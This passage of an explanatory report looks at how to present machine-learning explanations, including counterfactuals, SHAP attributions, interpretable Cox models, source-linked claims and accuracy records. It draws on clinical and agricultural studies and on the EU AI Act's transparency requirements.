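People also tend to read more into a counterfactual than it contains. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. A bank uses a model to refuse her a loan and explains that she should raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years. She assumes that the model would also accept a balance above $14,000, and that it would still accept her when she is 34 and earns a little more. If the model is a random forest, its decision may flip back and forth as the inputs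 change, so either assumption could be wrong and she could be refused again after doing everything the bank suggested.

A farmer would face the same difficulty with "The forecast would be 3 tonnes if the soil had 20 kilograms more nitrogen." By the time the farmer has added the nitrogen, the rainfall and temperature used in the model will have changed too.

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that include the range in which a counterfactual holds. In their example from German credit records, the advice to an applicant is to save 100 Deutschmarks, which holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. This is an odd condition for a loan, and without the card the applicant and the bank might both have missed it. The paper also proves that a counterfactual gives no information about the model's other predictions, in the sense defined earlier, if it holds neither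 for small changes to the suggested values nor for similar applicants.

Even a stable counterfactual can be dangerous as advice. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In one example, the patient would no longer be in the highest-risk group if their heart rate were lower, their breathing slower, their blood pressure higher and their supplied oxygen reduced. The model associates more supplied oxygen with higher risk, presumably because sicker patients get more of it. A nurse who turned the oxygen down would lower the predicted risk but might harm the patient.

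Brown and colleagues showed 39 American nurses and physicians three explanations for each of five patients: attributions, a counterfactual and a rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five inputs they considered most important, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

| Average | Attributions | Counterfactual | Rule |
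|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking of inputs | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The statements in the table are paraphrases. The paper recommends that developers put attributions first, but the differences are small and the comparison was slightly uneven. The attribution charts showed an average of 5.6 inputs, compared with 3.8 for the other two formats, so the charts gave more inputs to choose from for a list of five.

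The ratings for understanding are also hard to trust. The attributions were in standard deviations. In the paper's example, the supplied oxygen at one moment raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average for all the other readings. Few nurses are likely to know what that means for a patient, and the study did not test whether they did. All five patients were realistic high-risk cases, so the study does not show which format would help staff to reject a false alarm.

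Patients may prefer different explanations than physicians do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news item from November, describes a study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This is plausible, since patients may well want to know what would have led to a better result. However, the finding is about satisfaction, not understanding, and some clinicians in the German heart-failure study at first misread counterfactuals.

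For professionals, a counterfactual about the recommended action may be more useful than one about the prediction. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* describes a prototype for perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. One of the prototype's explanations described how the situation would have to change for the alternative action to be appropriate. A perfusionist can compare those circumstances with the patient's current state and watch for them during the operation.

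### Models that people can read directly

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using a model that needs no separate explanation. A common one in medicine is the Cox model, which estimates how quickly an event such as a fall occurs in people with given characteristics:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate of falls at time t among people who have not yet fallen, h₀(t) is the rate when all the inputs are zero, and each β is a fitted number for one input. If a yes-or-no input has a β of 0.26, its presence multiplies the rate by 1.3. Without interactions, the multiplier is the same whatever the person's other inputs. Readers can therefore work out the model's prediction for a different patient, which they can't do from a SHAP chart.

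The Scottish falls study shows how attributions can help to build such a model. Yan and Tsaftaris trained a complex model made of many decision trees and calculated its SHAP values. They then used these values to decide which of 59 inputs a Cox model could omit, which needed a curve instead of a straight line, and which interacted. The final model left out 15 inputs, used curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the area, and let the effect of age depend on frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and one class of medicine.

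The new model's concordance was 0.719, against 0.715 for the baseline Cox model. Concordance is the proportion of comparable pairs in which the person who fell sooner had the higher predicted risk, so the new model ranked about four more pairs in every thousand correctly. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is 0.001 to 0.007. The improvement is probably real but too small for a doctor to notice.

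The method did more when the researchers started with all 409 available inputs:

| | Baseline Cox model | Cox model designed with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Fitted numbers | 423 | 129 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 0.846 | 0.952 |

A calibration slope below 1 means that high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. The SHAP-guided Cox model was better calibrated than the other Cox model and had fewer than a third as many fitted numbers. These figures compare only the two Cox models, so they don't measure how much accuracy a hospital would gain or lose by choosing either over the complex model.

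How transparent a model is also depends on who is reading it. The 59-input version still has 70 fitted numbers, too many for a doctor to keep in mind, and the effect of age varies because it interacts with other inputs. A statistician can inspect the whole formula, and software can reliably answer "what if" questions from it, but the doctor still needs a well-designed display. Being able to read a model directly also doesn't make it causal. If people on a certain medicine fall more often, the reason may be the illness it treats.

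### Attributions for developers and auditors

Yan and Tsaftaris used the SHAP values as suggestions, then built the suggested model and tested it on the fifth of the data they had set aside, so they did not have to trust the values. A poor suggestion would have wasted an experiment, whereas a doctor who acts on a misleading chart has no such test.

Developers can do the same with an attribution that looks suspicious. Suppose the number of trailers at harvest has the largest contribution to a yield forecast. A developer can check when farmers recorded it, find that it wasn't available until after the harvest, remove it and test the model again on another season. If asthma seems to protect pneumonia patients, the developer can look up how hospitals treated them. An approximate ranking is enough to show where to look. A low rank doesn't rule out a problem with an input, though, because the method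 may have assigned its contribution to a correlated input.

An auditor who suspects a model of using a patient's sex can calculate marginal SHAP values. These are zero for any input the model ignores, so a clearly non-zero value would confirm the suspicion. But Günther and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest developer can manipulate SHAP explanations. The auditor therefore should not rely on charts from the company under audit, and needs access to the model itself to change the patient's sex and see whether the prediction changes.

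### Claims with links to their sources

A language model that gives medical advice can link each claim to a passage in a guideline or the patient's record. A reader can check the claim against the passage, which is impossible with "lactate 57 per cent". The link doesn't show that the passage influenced the advice, and a list of true claims can still omit the most important one.

A randomised trial of source-linked claims measured 356 clinicians' trust in a language model's advice. Trust is a poor substitute for correct decisions here, because links could raise it even if nobody opened them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. A trial that measures only trust cannot distinguish the improved accuracy from the false reliance.

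The maze experiments suggest that links will help mainly if they make advice much quicker to check. A link to the relevant sentence might do this, but a link to a 200-page guideline probably would not. The linked passage also has to support the claim. Some statements in the summaries of psychosis interviews contradicted their source.

Developers of numerical models can apply the same idea by linking each input to its record. A farmer who taps "90 millimetres" could see which gauge the reading came from and when that gauge last sent data. A doctor could see that the lactate result is nine hours old.

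### Confidence and past accuracy

If a model gives a diagnosis with 90 per cent confidence, it should be right in about nine out of ten such cases. The only way to check this is to look at past cases with known outcomes, so the record of those cases is more informative than the confidence figure alone.

There is little direct evidence that stating a model's confidence helps people judge when to rely on it. In the skin-disease experiments, every group saw the model's confidence, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of showing it. Wang's study is more encouraging about showing the model's past accuracy, as long as that accuracy was measured on similar cases.

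Information about a model's quality can also reassure people even if they learn little from it. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with results from a simulated clinical trial and a model's predictions for each patient. After reading about the model's quality, the physicians considered it more reliable, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about. Hussain concludes that clinicians may rely too much on such models even with tools designed to encourage critical appraisal.

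A result is easier to use than a description of a procedure. A clinician can understand "right in 16 of the last 20 patients like this one" without knowing about validation. But with only 20 patients, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 58 and 92 per cent. If the software widened its definition of "like this one" to include 200 patients, and the model had been right about 160 of them, the range would narrow to 74 to 85 per cent, but those patients would resemble this one less. The screen should therefore show the number of cases and how the software defines similarity.

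Seeing a model's past mistakes could also make people rely on it too little. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research showing that trust in an automated system drops quickly after errors and is hard to restore, and that physicians and patients tolerate an AI's mistakes less than a doctor's. Showing the doctor's own record as well would help. A model that is right in 16 cases out of 20 deserves more attention from a doctor who is right in 12 than from one who is right in 18.

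*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for studies that compare a prediction shown alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and the prediction's uncertainty. A fourth group should see the prediction and its uncertainty without an explanation. Otherwise, researchers won't know whether the explanation is worth including when the uncertainty is also shown.

### What EU law requires

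To meet the EU AI Act's transparency requirement, a company that supplies a high-risk system must give professional users instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* text. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for specific groups of people. The Act does not require percentage contributions, and information that helps users explain or interpret the output is mandatory only "where applicable". A company could therefore supply a SHAP chart and still break the law by leaving out the system's accuracy.

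The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties and changed how they apply to machinery. The Act's lists of products and uses determine which tools the duties cover. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists medical devices and laboratory tests in the section where Article 13 applies, and farm vehicles and machinery in the section where it does not apply directly.

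| Tool | Does Article 13 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, if the device requires outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in farm machinery | Not directly, but the machinery rules must include matching requirements | 2 August 2028 |
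| AI safety component in a tractor | Not directly; EU vehicle rules are to include matching requirements | No date in the amending regulation |
| Yield forecast | Probably not | – |

A yield forecast is unlikely to qualify as a safety component because the amended rules exclude systems intended only to assist users or optimise performance. datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines give agricultural yield forecasting as an example of a system that would not be a safety component. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026.

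Many hospital tools will also be exempt from the duties at first. A model already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
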